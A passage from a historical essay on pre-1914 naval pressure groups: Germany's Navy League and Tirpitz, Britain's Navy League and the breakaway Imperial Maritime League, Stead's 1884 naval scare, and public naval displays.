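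The cable of April 1910 gives a total of 1,031,339 members without a breakdown. Hurd's figures for the end of 1911 show that only 28 per cent of the 1,054,000 members had joined as individuals. *The Nationalist Fleet* (Park 2015) cites Eley for the statement that over 1.1 million Germans joined the League between 1898 and 1914. This is misleading, because most of them were members only through a club that had joined. Some people may also be counted twice, as individual members and through their veterans' association. The number of individual members is the better guide to how many people wanted a bigger navy enough to pay for a campaign, though many of them probably joined for the films.

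### Keim against Tirpitz, 1905-1908

From 1904, Keim and several of the most influential regional associations wanted more ships than Tirpitz did. They called for a third double squadron (about sixteen more battleships) and faster replacement of old ships, while Tirpitz was preparing the much more limited amendment of 1906. He had presented the Navy Laws to the Reichstag as a fixed and moderate plan, in contrast to the Kaiser's earlier "boundless" schemes. Rojek argues that a patriotic association with its own building programme threatened this image, because Tirpitz's authority depended on his being the expert who knew what Germany needed.

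In May 1905 the Kaiser rebuked the League's leaders, and Keim stepped back for a time without losing his influence. The leaders also disagreed among themselves. Ludwig von Würtzburg, the League's vice-president and chairman of its Bavarian association, complained that year about the agitation. He wrote that members had no reason to doubt that the Naval Office understood what the country needed. In his view, by opposing the government they only made Tirpitz's position in parliament harder and pretended to know better than the Kaiser and his expert.

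The quarrel reached a crisis over the Catholic Centre Party. In December 1906 the Centre helped defeat a request for money for the colonial war in South West Africa, and Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow dissolved the Reichstag. Although the League claimed to stand above the parties, Keim had it campaign against the Centre and the Social Democrats in the election, in contact with Bülow's office. The Centre gained a few seats. A Catholic newspaper in Munich then published some of Keim's letters, which exposed his activities.

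This was awkward for Tirpitz, who had needed the Centre's votes for the Navy Laws and might need them again. It was worse for the Bavarian association, which recruited in a mainly Catholic state. When the League made Keim its managing chairman in late 1907, Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria gave up his patronage of the Bavarian association. Prince Heinrich and the Kaiser also wanted the conflict to end. Early in 1908 Keim and the other leaders resigned, although many delegates still supported him. That summer Hans von Koester, a grand admiral who had commanded the fleet, became president.

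The League was certainly out of the Naval Office's control in these years. It was less clearly independent of the government, since Keim's attack on the Centre suited the chancellor at the time even though it harmed the navy minister. The activists also could not keep their leader once the princes turned against him. The League had taken royal patrons for respectability, and their patronage gave the court a way to discipline it.

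It is also hard to identify any ships that were added because of Keim. Ships beyond the naval ministry's request would be strong evidence for Eley's theory of pressure from below, but the 1906 amendment added only the six cruisers and no third double squadron. When the 1908 bill appeared, *Die Flotte* reported "great disappointment" in nationalist circles and reminded readers of the Kaiser's own words about how bitterly Germany needed a strong fleet. Tirpitz was by then asking for four capital ships a year, but even this very large programme did not satisfy the League's radicals.

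Keim may have helped Tirpitz without meaning to. A minister who asks for four ships looks reasonable next to a general who wants more, so some deputies may have found it easier to vote for the official bill. Tirpitz recalled that the parties were already competing in 1907 to support an amendment, which suggests that something had made ships popular. Würtzburg, who was close to the events, thought the agitation made Tirpitz's work harder, but he opposed Keim inside the League, so he isn't a neutral witness.

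### From Koester to the law of 1912

Diziol calls the League after 1908 a "moderate mass association". Koester got on much better with the Naval Office than Keim had. After the defeat over Morocco in 1911, the League pressed the government to build large cruisers faster, which was broadly what Tirpitz wanted, and campaigned for an amendment that the ministry was already seeking. Tirpitz had his own political reasons for the amendment and the shipyards had a commercial one, so the League's support was probably useful to him but not decisive.

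Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg tried to reduce the News Office's influence. Rojek connects this with one of the office's less visible jobs, supplying the Kaiser with daily press cuttings. Someone who selects what the Kaiser reads can affect naval policy without persuading voters. For a bill that divided the chancellor and the navy minister, this access may have been more useful to Tirpitz than many League branches.

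Keim, who had been the naval movement's most forceful agitator, founded the Army League in January 1912 and was now demanding money for the army. The Reichstag's priorities shifted back to the army that same year. The Navy League doesn't seem to have suffered much from losing him. Its individual membership grew from 298,000 at the end of 1911 to about 330,000 by 1914, so many members presumably had not joined because of his quarrels with the government.

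British observers at the time thought the League far more powerful. Hurd and Castle wrote in *German Sea-Power* (1914) that naval policy had passed largely out of the Kaiser's hands under the influence of a Navy League campaign and newspapers that reflected Tirpitz's views. A few lines later they describe Tirpitz as having long controlled naval policy, which fits the evidence for 1912 better. It must have been difficult to tell from London whether the League was pushing Tirpitz or following him.

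### Government tool or independent movement?

Older accounts described the League as an instrument of heavy industry and the state. In *Reshaping the Right*, Eley traces this view to Kehr and lists several later historians who repeated it. He had more or less set out to confirm it. According to Diziol, he planned his dissertation on the League as a case study for Wehler's idea of social imperialism, but dropped that interpretation after working through the Naval Office's files and the League's surviving records. He came to think that terms like social imperialism credit Bülow and Tirpitz with too much foresight and the ruling elites with too much unity, and he concluded that the League had become an independent middle-class movement.

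Konrad Schilling, who wrote the first detailed study, worked mainly from the files of the Foreign Office, the government and the Reichstag, and stopped at 1908. He too placed the League, at least for part of its history, among the radical nationalists. Deist used the files of the Naval Office and the Naval Cabinet, the Kaiser's personal naval staff, and found what Diziol calls a "love-hate" relationship between the naval authorities and the League's leaders. This is probably the best evidence for Eley, because it comes from the officials who, on the older view, controlled the League, and they would not have worried so much about an organization they controlled.

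Diziol studies the League's local branches. Hering reports his conclusion that ordinary members helped to shape the League's message, and that politicians, businessmen and officers did not impose it from above. This conclusion mainly concerns what the fleet meant to people as a symbol, alongside the flag, the Kaiser and the sailors in their blue uniforms. It helps to explain why the German middle classes accepted naval spending so readily. Members could have shaped that meaning without having any say in how many ships Germany laid down.

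Each reading fits part of the period. The founders intended the League to be a government tool, and after 1908 it more or less was. Eley's description fits the years from 1902 to 1908, when the League was at its loudest and failed to get the fleet it wanted. There is a stronger case that the News Office influenced the programme, since it was at work before the first Navy Law and had access to the press, the professors and the Kaiser. But it belonged to the ministry asking for the ships, which supports the idea that the Naval Office was itself the most important interest group behind the German fleet.

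### Did any deputy change his vote?

The files contain much more about effort than about results. Heeringen judged his success by following naval coverage in newspapers and magazines, and by what he called small indications. He could not measure public opinion, let alone trace its influence on the Reichstag. If more papers wrote favourably about the fleet, the cause could have been his work, or world events and the growth of German trade.

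Tirpitz also lobbied deputies directly. According to Rojek, he handed out simple tables in the Reichstag showing the planned structure of the fleet, while his staff cultivated good personal relations with members. From 1902 the navy took deputies to visit its bases, where Tirpitz or his officers showed them round ships and dockyards and answered their questions. The navy did not invite the Social Democrats until after their election gains in 1912. A deputy who came to support the fleet in these years might have listened to his local League branch, enjoyed the trip, followed his party leaders or believed the strategic argument. The Naval Office's files don't show which of these influences mattered, because its officials recorded their own activities rather than deputies' reasons for voting.

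A letter in which a deputy explained that League members in his constituency had forced him to vote as he did would be good evidence, and so would party minutes from just before a vote. Such letters might have ended up at the League's head office, among other places, but its records are gone. Another approach would be to compare constituencies and see whether deputies from places with strong branches voted for ships more often. But the League probably recruited best in towns that already elected deputies who favoured the navy, so even a close match between membership and votes would not show which came first.

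## The British Navy League and its breakaway rival: papers and local branches

The German Navy League's head office papers have disappeared, but many of the British League's survive. Thompson (2023), an archivist at the National Maritime Museum, describes the annual reports and committee papers that the League's successor, a sea cadet charity, gave to the museum in 2019. One of the League's angriest members also kept his committee agendas and letters, and the papers of a rival league that he helped to found in 1908. The historian N. C. Fleming has worked through this second set, in which readers can follow the quarrel between the two leagues almost meeting by meeting.

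### Out of a press scare

In 1894 Spenser Wilkinson, the military correspondent of the *Pall Mall Gazette*, started a naval scare with a series of articles. According to Thompson, he wanted an association of voters to force the government to reorganise its defence planning. Wilkinson helped to arrange the Navy League's first formal meeting on 10 January 1895, but soon fell out with other members over whether the League should pass judgement on Admiralty decisions.

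The League published six aims. It would teach people how much Britain depended on imports, persuade them to see naval spending as insurance, and enlist supporters from all classes. It also meant to keep the navy above party politics, link naval supremacy with prosperity and liberty, and unite the empire behind the cause. The League's main practical demand was the two-power standard. At an early branch meeting in 1897, a speaker warned about France and Russia, as Germany was not yet the main rival.

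The League grew slowly. *The Imperial Maritime League* (Fleming, 2016) gives it 14,000 members by 1901, mostly in port towns and the fee-paying public schools. *The Navy League, the Rising Generation and the First World War* (Fleming, 2020) reproduces a 1908 list that names more than twenty school branches. But in 1897 the League had branches inland, in Bath, Bedford and Cambridge, as well as in the ports of Bristol and Liverpool, while a Leamington newspaper complained that Portsmouth, Chatham and Devonport, which depended on the navy, had none. If the League had mainly represented people who earned their living from naval spending, these dockyard towns should have been among the first to join.

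The League's most popular invention was Trafalgar Day. On 21 October 1895, at the suggestion of the journalist Arnold White, it laid a wreath at Nelson's Column. *Trafalgar Day*, a chapter of *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain*, describes that first display as modest. A year later, by some estimates, over half a million people came to see the decorated column, and the League met to work out how it could benefit. Even if the estimates are much too high, very few of these visitors joined the League, which admitted in its own journal that many had only come to look.

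Peace campaigners called the ceremony jingoism, and Arthur Conan Doyle thought it unchivalrous to exult over a beaten enemy. George Bernard Shaw suggested pulling the column down. From 1900 the League also dedicated a wreath to the French and Spanish sailors who had died in the battle, and it kept the centenary in 1905 fairly restrained because Britain was by then on friendly terms with France.

### The quarrel over Fisher

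In its early years the League was criticised whenever it attacked naval policy, and in 1902 it stopped doing so and concentrated on educating the public. Fisher's reforms made it hard for the League to stay silent on policy. He was bringing ships home from distant stations to concentrate them in the North Sea, changing the reserve fleet and building dreadnoughts. His critics suspected that his real purpose was to save money, especially after the Liberals came to power. They were partly right, as Johnson (2013) notes in *The Militarization of the State*. Fisher had hoped for savings, and the naval estimates from 1906-07 to 1908-09 were on average about 15 per cent below those of 1904-05.

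Harold Wyatt, who had sat on the League's committee since 1895, wanted to attack Fisher openly. He was a Unionist, as Conservatives and their Liberal Unionist allies were then called, and he believed that nations needed war to stay healthy. In November 1906 he proposed recruiting mayors and chambers of commerce to a campaign against Fisher. When the committee refused, he condemned Fisher in the press. Lionel Horton-Smith, a younger barrister and fellow committee member, joined him.

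In May 1907 the two men asked the committee to issue statements on disarmament and on the shortage of warships in the Caribbean. Sir Frederick Pollock, another member, objected that the two seemed to imagine every government in Europe watching the committee, when "our action is very little noticed in England". Pollock was trying to win an argument, but he had little reason to belittle a body he belonged to, so his remark is a useful check on the League's public boasts.

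Wyatt and Horton-Smith lost a vote at the annual meeting by 44 to 27 and forced a second meeting in July. They won there by 87 to 73 among those present, but lost by 897 to 559 once proxies were counted. Fleming concludes that the dissidents spoke for a narrow majority of the leading activists but not for the wider membership. August Keim's supporters in Germany also wanted more ships than the ministry did, but the court stopped them, whereas in Britain the League's own members stopped the dissidents with their postal votes.

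### The breakaway league

On 27 January 1908 Wyatt and Horton-Smith launched the Imperial Maritime League. It demanded the two-power standard plus 10 per cent, and a strategy department in the Admiralty. Rudyard Kipling and Conan Doyle joined, as did several newspaper editors. The founders also recruited eminent people to a "general council", promising them that they would have no work to do. The council had 966 members in 1911.

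The new league didn't publish its membership, so Fleming estimates it from the accounts. The league took £776 in subscriptions in its first year, which he thinks could mean about 900 members. The estimate is rough because subscriptions ranged from one shilling for working people to five guineas for an honorary vice-president. If everyone had paid the ordinary guinea, £776 would mean about 740 people, but at a shilling each it would mean more than 15,000. Fleming says membership appears to have doubled by 1911, when the league reported subscriptions of £1,363. But that sum covers eighteen months, so the yearly rate had risen by only about a sixth. The only firm figure is the total of 1,460 that the league's secretary gave in July 1914. Fleming's short article for the British Library, *Scaremonger or Patriot?* (2015), says over a thousand people left the old League for the new one, which seems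 high beside these numbers.

The league spent most of its money on campaigns. Between July 1910 and December 1911 it spent £6,186, far more than it received in subscriptions, and covered much of the difference through special appeals. Wyatt and Horton-Smith had earlier put £707 of their own towards a 700-page book of their letters and press cuttings. Fleming's account of the league's income mentions no arms firm, and the two men seem to have been enthusiasts who lost money on navalism.

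They were also openly partisan. Wyatt campaigned against Winston Churchill, then a Liberal, in a 1908 by-election. In 1909 the league collected 140,203 signatures against the People's Budget, although some of the budget's new taxes were meant to pay for the extra dreadnoughts the league had demanded. It proposed a £100 million defence loan instead.

### How the small league changed the large one

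Fleming's main finding is that the new league had little direct effect on the government but made the old one more combative. The change started before the split was complete. In July 1907, just before the second meeting, the committee released an article questioning how the Admiralty had positioned its fleets, hoping to blunt the dissidents' attack. In late 1908 the League called on Arthur Balfour, the Unionist leader, to challenge the government over the navy. During the January 1910 election it told voters in its journal that they had to choose between being a "patriot" and a "traitor". It also gave MPs more say in its councils and recruited working-class and lower-middle-class members.

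Alarm about Germany rose sharply in the same years and would have pushed any navy league in this direction. Fleming's best evidence that the rival mattered comes from June 1909, after the naval scare. A committee of MPs who supported the navy complained that the new league was gaining prominence at the old one's expense and asked the two to reconcile. The new league refused, and the old one began to discuss reforming itself. The old league was reacting at least partly to its rival, though nobody can say how much this contributed to its later growth.

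The Navy League's success led to the decline of its breakaway rival. Horton-Smith and Wyatt resigned from the rival league in 1913, officially because of ill health, and its next secretary spent much of his time denying that it was dying. It closed in 1921 for lack of public interest.

### The Naval Prize Bill

The new league had its greatest success in a campaign about the laws of war at sea. In 1907 the powers agreed at The Hague on an international court to rule on merchant ships captured in wartime. The Declaration of London of 1909 set out the rules the court would apply, and the Liberal government's Naval Prize Bill was meant to bring the scheme into British law. Wyatt argued that the scheme would let an enemy starve Britain. The Declaration did protect food unless it was going to the enemy's forces, but it gave complete protection only to a list of raw materials. The list included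 nuts, which the league attacked in a manifesto on "Monkey food for Britain!"

The campaign against the Declaration began in October 1910. The Unionists did not take up the issue at the December election, and the old Navy League stayed neutral. Chambers of commerce across the country then opposed the Declaration. Wyatt had also written to the chambers in 1908, but only one had asked for a speaker. By 1911 the subject had changed to one that affected shipping and insurance. In June Balfour agreed to address one of the league's meetings in the City of London. The league then organised a petition to the king, with a list of petitioners headed by 310 chambers, companies and societies, along with 558 admirals and generals.

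The government still carried the bill through the Commons, by 301 to 231 at its second reading and 172 to 125 at its third. Unionist peers had been inclined to avoid a vote, but the league wrote to them demanding one, and in December 1911 the Lords rejected the bill by 145 to 53. The historian Avner Offer attributed the opposition to "an invisible hand", but Fleming thinks it came from the visible and tireless work of the league and its allies.

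Fleming is persuasive about the timing, because the league was campaigning before either the party leaders or the businessmen took an interest. But it did not win alone. Fleming calls the Unionist MP Gibson Bowles the central figure in the campaign, and the Lords had a large Unionist majority that was glad to defeat a Liberal measure. Many of the peers who spoke wanted to renegotiate the Declaration rather than abandon it. The vote added no ships to the fleet, and the Admiralty was already planning an economic blockade of Germany regardless of what the diplomats signed. Still, the case shows that a league of perhaps a thousand people could help to defeat a bill when businessmen and a party with a majority in one chamber wanted the same thing.

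### What members did in Worcester

Worcester is a cathedral city 60 to 70 miles from the sea. No records of its Navy League branch survive, so *Empire, Community, and the Limits of 'Sea-Mindedness'* (Fleming 2023) reconstructs the branch's history from local newspapers and the League's journal. The Reverend C. Poyntz Sanderson started the branch with a lecture in December 1896. He showed lantern slides of Worcester's bridge and cathedral and told his listeners that they were as exposed to invaders as their forefathers had been. The audience sang "Rule, Britannia!" when he mentioned it.

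By 1899 the branch had 150 members, of whom 26 were full members and 124 were associates paying a reduced rate. The full members included two mayors, a general and two cathedral canons. Fleming gives the full subscription as a shilling a year, but this can't be right, because the branch reported £32 4s. in subscriptions in March 1900, when it had 141 members. If full members paid a guinea and associates a shilling, the 1899 membership would have produced £33 10s., which is very close to the reported sum. In that case the 26 full members supplied about four-fifths of the income, so the branch depended on the local elite for money, although it had recruited shopkeepers or workers in some numbers.

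Much of what members did was fairly mild. They sent speakers and books about the empire to working men's clubs, and gave schools flags, maps and essay prizes. In 1905 more than a thousand schoolchildren took part in a Trafalgar Day demonstration. Sanderson believed that public opinion would move MPs, who would move ministers. At the 1900 election the branch asked parliamentary candidates in the county whether they supported the League's aims. The newspapers published replies from three Conservatives and one Liberal, all of whom said yes. The branch had little lobbying to do where MPs already agreed with it, and Worcester itself returned a Conservative at every general election in the period.

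The branch stopped growing at around 150 members. Sanderson moved away in 1902, and in 1906 members at a poorly attended annual meeting decided to concentrate on schools. People who shared the League's views could also join the Tariff Reform League, which promised to protect Worcester's glove and porcelain makers, or the National Service League, which campaigned for compulsory military training and ran popular shooting competitions. At a school old boys' dinner in 1902, a speaker got a laugh just by saying he had learned of the navy's weakness from the Navy League.

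The Worcester branch passed a resolution for eight dreadnoughts in 1909, but that year's excitement did not revive it. Other branches in the region did better. Cheltenham's grew from 75 members to 300 in two years, and Birmingham's had 617 in 1913. Worcester may therefore be a poor guide to the League's later growth, but it shows how quickly enthusiasm could fade once an energetic secretary left.

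### Liberal members and the size of the League

By June 1908, seventy-five MPs had joined the League, some of them Liberals, whose party had come to power promising peace and lower spending. Fleming, drawing on Matthew Johnson's *The Liberal Party and the Navy League in Britain before the Great War* (2011), writes that Liberal supporters were especially keen on the idea of the navy as a force for peace, because it protected free trade. They also saw a strong fleet as an alternative to a large army on the Prussian model.

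The Liberal Party was divided over armaments. Johnson, in *Peace and Retrenchment?*, reports that more than 100 MPs supported a committee for reducing them, while total defence spending rose from £59.2 million in 1906 to £77.2 million in 1913. Wyatt saw the Liberals in the Navy League as proof that it had gone soft. But they may have helped the cause more than he did, because they sat on the government's side of the House and could make support for a large navy respectable there.

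On the eve of the war the League claimed 100,000 members across the British empire. It also claimed a "vast increase" in working-class membership during 1913, but gave no figure, in a report printed in New Zealand in the Dominion's *The Navy League* (1914). Even if all 100,000 members had lived in Britain, they would have made up only about one person in 460, whereas one German in 200 was an individual member of the German League. The International Churchill Society (2017) states that the Navy League, its rival and the National Service League could together claim more "members and adherents" than any political party. The two naval leagues accounted for only about 101,000 of these, and adherents need not have paid a subscription.

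In May 1914 the League openly expressed disappointment in its journal at having fewer members than the German League. One reason for the gap is that the Naval Office helped to create the German League and gave it royal patrons and official material, whereas the British League grew out of a newspaper campaign. Fleming also points to the countries' different politics and to competition from other patriotic leagues. The historian Arthur Marder thought that most British people already believed in a powerful fleet and needed only reminding, which "does not engender mass enthusiasm". If he was right, the League's small membership is a poor measure of the navy's popularity, and a government could have felt strong pressure to build ships even if hardly anyone had joined.

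### What the papers can prove

Minute books and agendas are good evidence for Fleming's account of how one league affected the other. Subscription lists are harder to interpret, as the Worcester figures show. Like the German files, none of these records can show why a minister ordered a ship. The Imperial Maritime League took credit for the Admiralty inquiry of 1909 and the new naval war staff of 1912, but Fleming finds that ministers and admirals made these decisions independently of the league.

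In one case the league may have affected the budget without knowing it. Early in 1908 it invited Lord Esher, an influential defence adviser, to join its council. He refused in a public letter, which said that everyone in Germany would welcome Fisher's fall. The Kaiser was offended and wrote directly to Lord Tweedmouth, the minister in charge of the Admiralty. The resulting embarrassment contributed to Tweedmouth's removal two months later, and according to Fleming the affair shifted the pressure for economies from the navy to the army. Wyatt and Horton-Smith did not know this, so a historian who read only their papers would have missed it.

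## Newspapers, naval displays and public enthusiasm

Lord Esher, whose public letter helped to end Lord Tweedmouth's time at the Admiralty in 1908, had been using the press for decades. In 1884, when he was still Reginald Brett, he passed political information to W. T. Stead, editor of the *Pall Mall Gazette*, a London evening paper, and put him in touch with naval officers. Stead's articles that autumn set off the first of three naval scares. The others came in 1888 and 1893, and a large shipbuilding programme followed each of the three. The campaigners were worried about France and Russia, and British navalists had been campaigning for thirteen years when Tirpitz took office in 1897, so these scares can't have been a response to him.

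### Stead and "The Truth about the Navy"

O'Shea (2017), in *The Anatomy of Panic*, traces the 1884 campaign from the officers to the Cabinet. Hugh Oakley Arnold-Forster had been writing about the navy's weakness to little effect, and he approached Stead in the summer. Stead then checked the story with others, including Brett, who knew the secret findings of a royal commission on the defence of the empire's ports. He also interviewed Admiral Sir Astley Cooper Key, the First Naval Lord (later called First Sea Lord). Captain John Fisher, the future Lord Fisher, was then at the navy's gunnery school and supplied information too, most likely at the prompting of his superior, Admiral Sir Geoffrey Phipps Hornby. Key, Fisher and Hornby were all serving officers helping a newspaper attack the government they worked for.

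In 1897 Stead quoted Key as saying that the officers had done "everything short of resigning our offices" to wake the government up. Stead was defending himself against a charge of sensationalism, so the words may not be exactly Key's. But Key made much the same complaint in writing in October 1884, when he advised the Admiralty that the navy could not keep its supremacy on the money it was getting.

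On 15 September Stead put twelve questions to the Admiralty in *What is the Truth about the Navy?*, on matters such as fast cruisers, trained gunners, repairs and the safety of the coaling stations, the overseas ports where steam warships refuelled. One question asked whether the navy was irresistibly superior to any combination of fleets that might reasonably attack it, a much harder test than a comparison with France alone. Stead was writing for Liberals, whose party was in power and disliked military spending. He argued that Britain grew the grain for only a third of its bread, so free trade depended on command of the sea. Even Richard Cobden, the free-trade campaigner and critic of armaments, had said he would spend £100 million if necessary to stay ahead of France.

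Three days later Stead introduced the answers, by "One Who Knows the Facts", in *A Startling Revelation*. They ran to five pages, which Stead called entirely without precedent for his paper. The anonymous writer conceded that Britain still led in first-class ironclads, the best armoured battleships, but found serious shortages of older ironclads, cruisers, torpedo boats and modern guns. He asked for another £1 million a year for shipbuilding.

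Stead then kept the story going with carefully chosen letters and extracts from other newspapers. When he quoted the *Saturday Review*, he cut its reminder that others had already published much the same information. On 23 September he filled two pages with press extracts, almost all favourable, and included one hostile article, which made the selection look balanced. He did later quote foreign papers that dismissed the agitation as a familiar manoeuvre. The number of articles and letters in the *Pall Mall Gazette* that month mostly reflects Stead's skill as an editor.

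### What the Cabinet had planned before September

Ministers had not planned a large naval programme before the articles appeared. In January 1884 Gladstone, the prime minister, persuaded the Cabinet to cut about £2 million from the army and navy estimates. The naval estimates that followed raised no single item by much more than £50,000, and in March the government refused a parliamentary inquiry into the navy.

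Lord Northbrook, the minister in charge of the Admiralty, remarked that if he had another three or four million pounds he would find it hard to decide how to spend it. Cesario (2016), in *The Admiralty, Popular Navalism, and the Journalist as Middleman, 1884-1914*, gives the usual version, in which Northbrook was speaking of the navy's whole budget. O’Shea accepts Northbrook's explanation that he meant only large ironclads, which were changing so fast that a big order might be a waste. The remark did not help his reputation, and historians have generally considered him one of the least effectual First Lords of the Victorian era, according to *Lord Northbrook's 1885 Response to William T. Stead's Criticisms of Naval Preparedness*.

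After Stead's articles, W. H. Smith, a Conservative who had held Northbrook's post, called for an inquiry in the morning papers. Northbrook was away in Egypt, and on 30 September Stead complained in *The Responsibility for the Navy* that this left nobody responsible for the fleet. On 23 October Smith asked Gladstone in the Commons what he would do about public anxiety. Gladstone put off a full answer until 2 December. By then Hugh Childers, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, had drawn up a plan to spend £10.7 million on the army and navy over five years.

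Gladstone accepted that "something must be done" but reduced the total to £5.5 million. He cut commercial harbours, military ports and naval works, and kept the ships, their guns and the coaling stations. O'Shea points out that ships and coaling stations had attracted the most public attention, since Stead had followed his first articles with a series on the stations. This is unusually direct evidence that a newspaper campaign affected the contents of a budget as well as its size.

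The money paid for four first-class ironclads, five armoured cruisers, two torpedo rams, ten scouts and thirty torpedo boats, on top of the regular estimates. Shipbuilding received about £3 million over the five years, or £600,000 a year, three-fifths of what "One Who Knows the Facts" had asked for. Edward Hamilton, Gladstone's private secretary, called the programme "a surrender to the scare got up in the Pall Mall Gazette".

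Ministers were also under pressure from shipowners worried by French colonial expansion, and from MPs who argued that ordering warships while the northern shipyards were short of work would relieve distress and get the ships cheaply. But admirals and MPs had made most of Stead's points in 1883 without getting a programme. They had written mainly for Conservatives and readers of the service press, whereas Stead reached Liberals who had assumed that the navy was strong enough. It is very unlikely that a Gladstone government would have found £5.5 million in 1884 without him.

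People at the time disagreed about whether the navy needed the money, and even about how many ships Britain and France had. In March Admiral Sir John Hay, a Conservative MP, counted 40 usable British ironclads against 34 French. In December the Admiralty's spokesman gave figures that add up to 37 against 24. The historian Roger Parkinson argues that navalists inflated the French total with wooden-hulled ships of a kind that Britain was already retiring. O'Shea replies that these ships had thick armour and powerful guns, and that nobody then knew how they would perform in battle. He adds that a war scare with Russia in 1885 confirmed that the British fleet was unprepared, which could be true even if it was larger than its rivals.

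### Beresford, Hornby and the Naval Defence Act

Captain Lord Charles Beresford was famous for taking a small ship, HMS Condor, close under the forts of Alexandria in 1882 to silence their guns. By 1888 he was also a member of parliament. On 10 May 1888 he and Hornby, with a group of officers and City of London businessmen, placed a notice in *The Times* under the heading "strictly non-political". It warned that a great war might break out at any moment and that British trade would be at the enemy's mercy.

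The organisers also handed the notice round the City and called a public meeting for the following week. Keeling writes in *Great Britain's Danger* that the meeting consisted almost entirely of military, naval and commercial men, and that few people came from outside London. Many speakers attacked "government by party" for neglecting the fleet. By January 1889 Lord Salisbury's Conservative government had drawn up the plans for the Naval Defence Act.

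The Naval Defence Act of 1889 provided for 70 ships, ten of them battleships. It cost £21.5 million, nearly four times as much as the programme of 1884, and formally adopted the two-power standard. Historians have often described it as the result of a popular campaign. Keeling (2018), in *British Liberal Internationalism in Retreat*, rejects this view completely. He argues that the campaigners misrepresented the navy's strength and drew a weak political response. He also examined the Commons votes of April and May 1889 and found that the Liberals, though disorganised, repeatedly voted against the programme. Parliament was therefore divided over the programme, whatever the newspapers suggested.

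O'Shea gives public opinion more weight than Keeling does. He thinks that hardly anyone in Britain opposed naval supremacy and that people disagreed only about whether it was in danger. The two historians differ partly because they mean different things by "the public". O'Shea mostly studies people who wrote to newspapers, published articles or spoke in Parliament. These people did take up the cause, but Keeling doubts that they represented anyone else.

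In 1882 the War Office stirred up a press scare that a proposed Channel tunnel would let in a French army, and the government stopped the project. Later writers assumed that the public had been overwhelmingly hostile to the tunnel. But Keeling also studied how local debating societies dealt with it between 1882 and 1893, and he finds substantial support, especially in working-class organisations. The press could have misjudged opinion on the navy too, although a strong fleet was much less controversial than a tunnel to France.

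It is less clear than in 1884 that the campaign changed the government's mind. The Conservatives had friends and relations throughout the services, and Keeling thinks their MPs needed little persuading. He also thinks Salisbury gave up a commitment to measured defence spending when he put himself at the head of the new policy. If so, someone had persuaded him, perhaps the speakers at the public meeting or the admirals in private. Both could have influenced him in the eight months between the meeting and the plans.

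### Spencer's complaint, 1893-94

The next scare came when the Naval Defence Act programme was running out. O'Shea notices the same pattern in 1888, when the programme of 1884 was nearing its end and spending would otherwise have fallen. This timing fits McNeill's loop rather well but doesn't prove it, since an admiral who cared only about the French fleet would also ask for new ships when the old programme ended.

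The Liberals were back in office, with Earl Spencer at the Admiralty. In January 1894 he told one of his admirals that he had always been ready to do what the navy needed, and complained that, because of the scare, "whatever we do will be claimed as the result". Spencer had an interest in saying so. John Colomb, a veteran navalist writer, claimed the opposite in 1900. He said the Admiralty regularly condemned proposals from Parliament and the press and then quietly adopted them. O’Shea believes Spencer about his intentions but thinks public alarm gave him leverage over colleagues who wanted to save money.

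Gladstone, who was 84, refused to accept Spencer's programme. In a memorandum of 20 January he objected that it went beyond what the public expected, endangered sound finance and would encourage militarism in Germany, France and Russia. Only one other minister supported him. Gladstone resigned in March and the navy got its ships, as Fisher, who was Third Naval Lord at the time, later recalled.

In 1884 the officers had needed an editor to get past ministers, but ten years later they had a minister's support, while the newspapers and the Conservative opposition pressed the Cabinet from outside. The case that the press created the programme is therefore much weaker for 1894. Keeling, though, finds it curious that a Cabinet made up largely of men who disliked heavy defence spending agreed so readily. His explanation is that by the 1890s they took Britain's vulnerability for granted, because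 officers and their allies had insisted on it for over a decade. If he is right, the earlier scares still influenced the Cabinet in 1894, an effect that historians would miss if they only compared the dates of articles and Cabinet decisions.

### Directed navalism

Cesario calls the method behind these campaigns "directed navalism". He means deliberate cooperation between serving naval officers of captain's rank and above, the editors and naval correspondents of large national newspapers and periodicals, and members of both Houses of Parliament. They wanted different things from the movement but put their differences aside. Much of the work consisted of leaks, private deals and late-night meetings, so the evidence for it is in letters more than in print.

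Cesario contrasts this with "soft" navalism, meaning cheap adventure stories, the Navy League, fund-raising drives and fleet reviews. Soft navalism was more popular and in the end more successful, but he thinks it could not have flourished without the earlier work of the officers, journalists and politicians. In Germany the Naval Office did this work itself, through the News Office. In Britain no central office directed it, and the officers were often working against their own minister.

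The partnership began to break down after 1906, during the quarrels over Fisher's reforms. Beresford and Fisher, who had each helped run a campaign in the 1880s, became bitter enemies. Cesario concludes that directed navalism had collapsed before the war. He quotes a 1909 novel, *The Swoop of the Vulture*, to show how far opinion had moved since Northbrook's remark. Its author wanted the nation to give up schooling, poor relief and old age pensions if necessary to pay for the fleet.

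The largest British programme of the race, the eight capital ships of 1909-10, came after the partnership between admirals and editors had begun to break down, in a year when the newspapers were again full of leaks and slogans. Cesario can answer that navalist ideas had spread so widely by then that nobody needed to direct them. The other explanation is that by 1909 Germany really was building dreadnoughts quickly, and the British government would have ordered more ships however badly the two groups were getting on.

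### Crowds at launches and fleet reviews

In 1887 the Royal Navy assembled at Spithead, off Portsmouth, for Queen Victoria's Golden Jubilee. The historian Jan Rüger regards this review as the Admiralty's first deliberate exercise in public relations. His book *The Great Naval Game* (2007) compares naval reviews and warship launches in Britain and Germany. In both countries these events became more frequent, more elaborate and more expensive than at any time since the late eighteenth century, and they regularly drew hundreds of thousands of spectators. Popular newspapers and the cinema brought them to millions more.

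Officials in both countries saw naval displays as a way to educate the public about the navy. Many historians have gone further and treated them as a way for governments to manipulate the masses. Rüger thinks this overstates the officials' power, because newspapers and film companies had their own audiences to please and changed the displays in ways the authorities could not control. He also doubts that the navalists of the radical right were as important as historians have claimed. His evidence includes private diaries and the secret reports of undercover policemen, who recorded what workers and spectators said when they thought no official was listening.

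The navy made a good national symbol, particularly in Germany, where the army kept its regional traditions but the fleet belonged to the whole empire. People could enjoy the fleet as a symbol, or its displays as a day out with flags, bands and royalty, without having an opinion on how many battleships the country needed. Rüger points out that the celebrations continued after 1909, although Britain had by then effectively won the race. Public interest evidently didn't depend on a close contest.

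Attendance is also a poor measure of political support because going to a launch took only an afternoon, whereas a larger fleet meant higher taxes every year. People who enjoyed the launches did not necessarily accept the taxes. Even the Imperial Maritime League had petitioned against the budget that was to pay for the dreadnoughts it wanted. In Germany, the crowds grew in the same years as the vote for the Social Democrats, who opposed the naval programme. Some of those voters must have built the ships, and they probably cheered at the launches.

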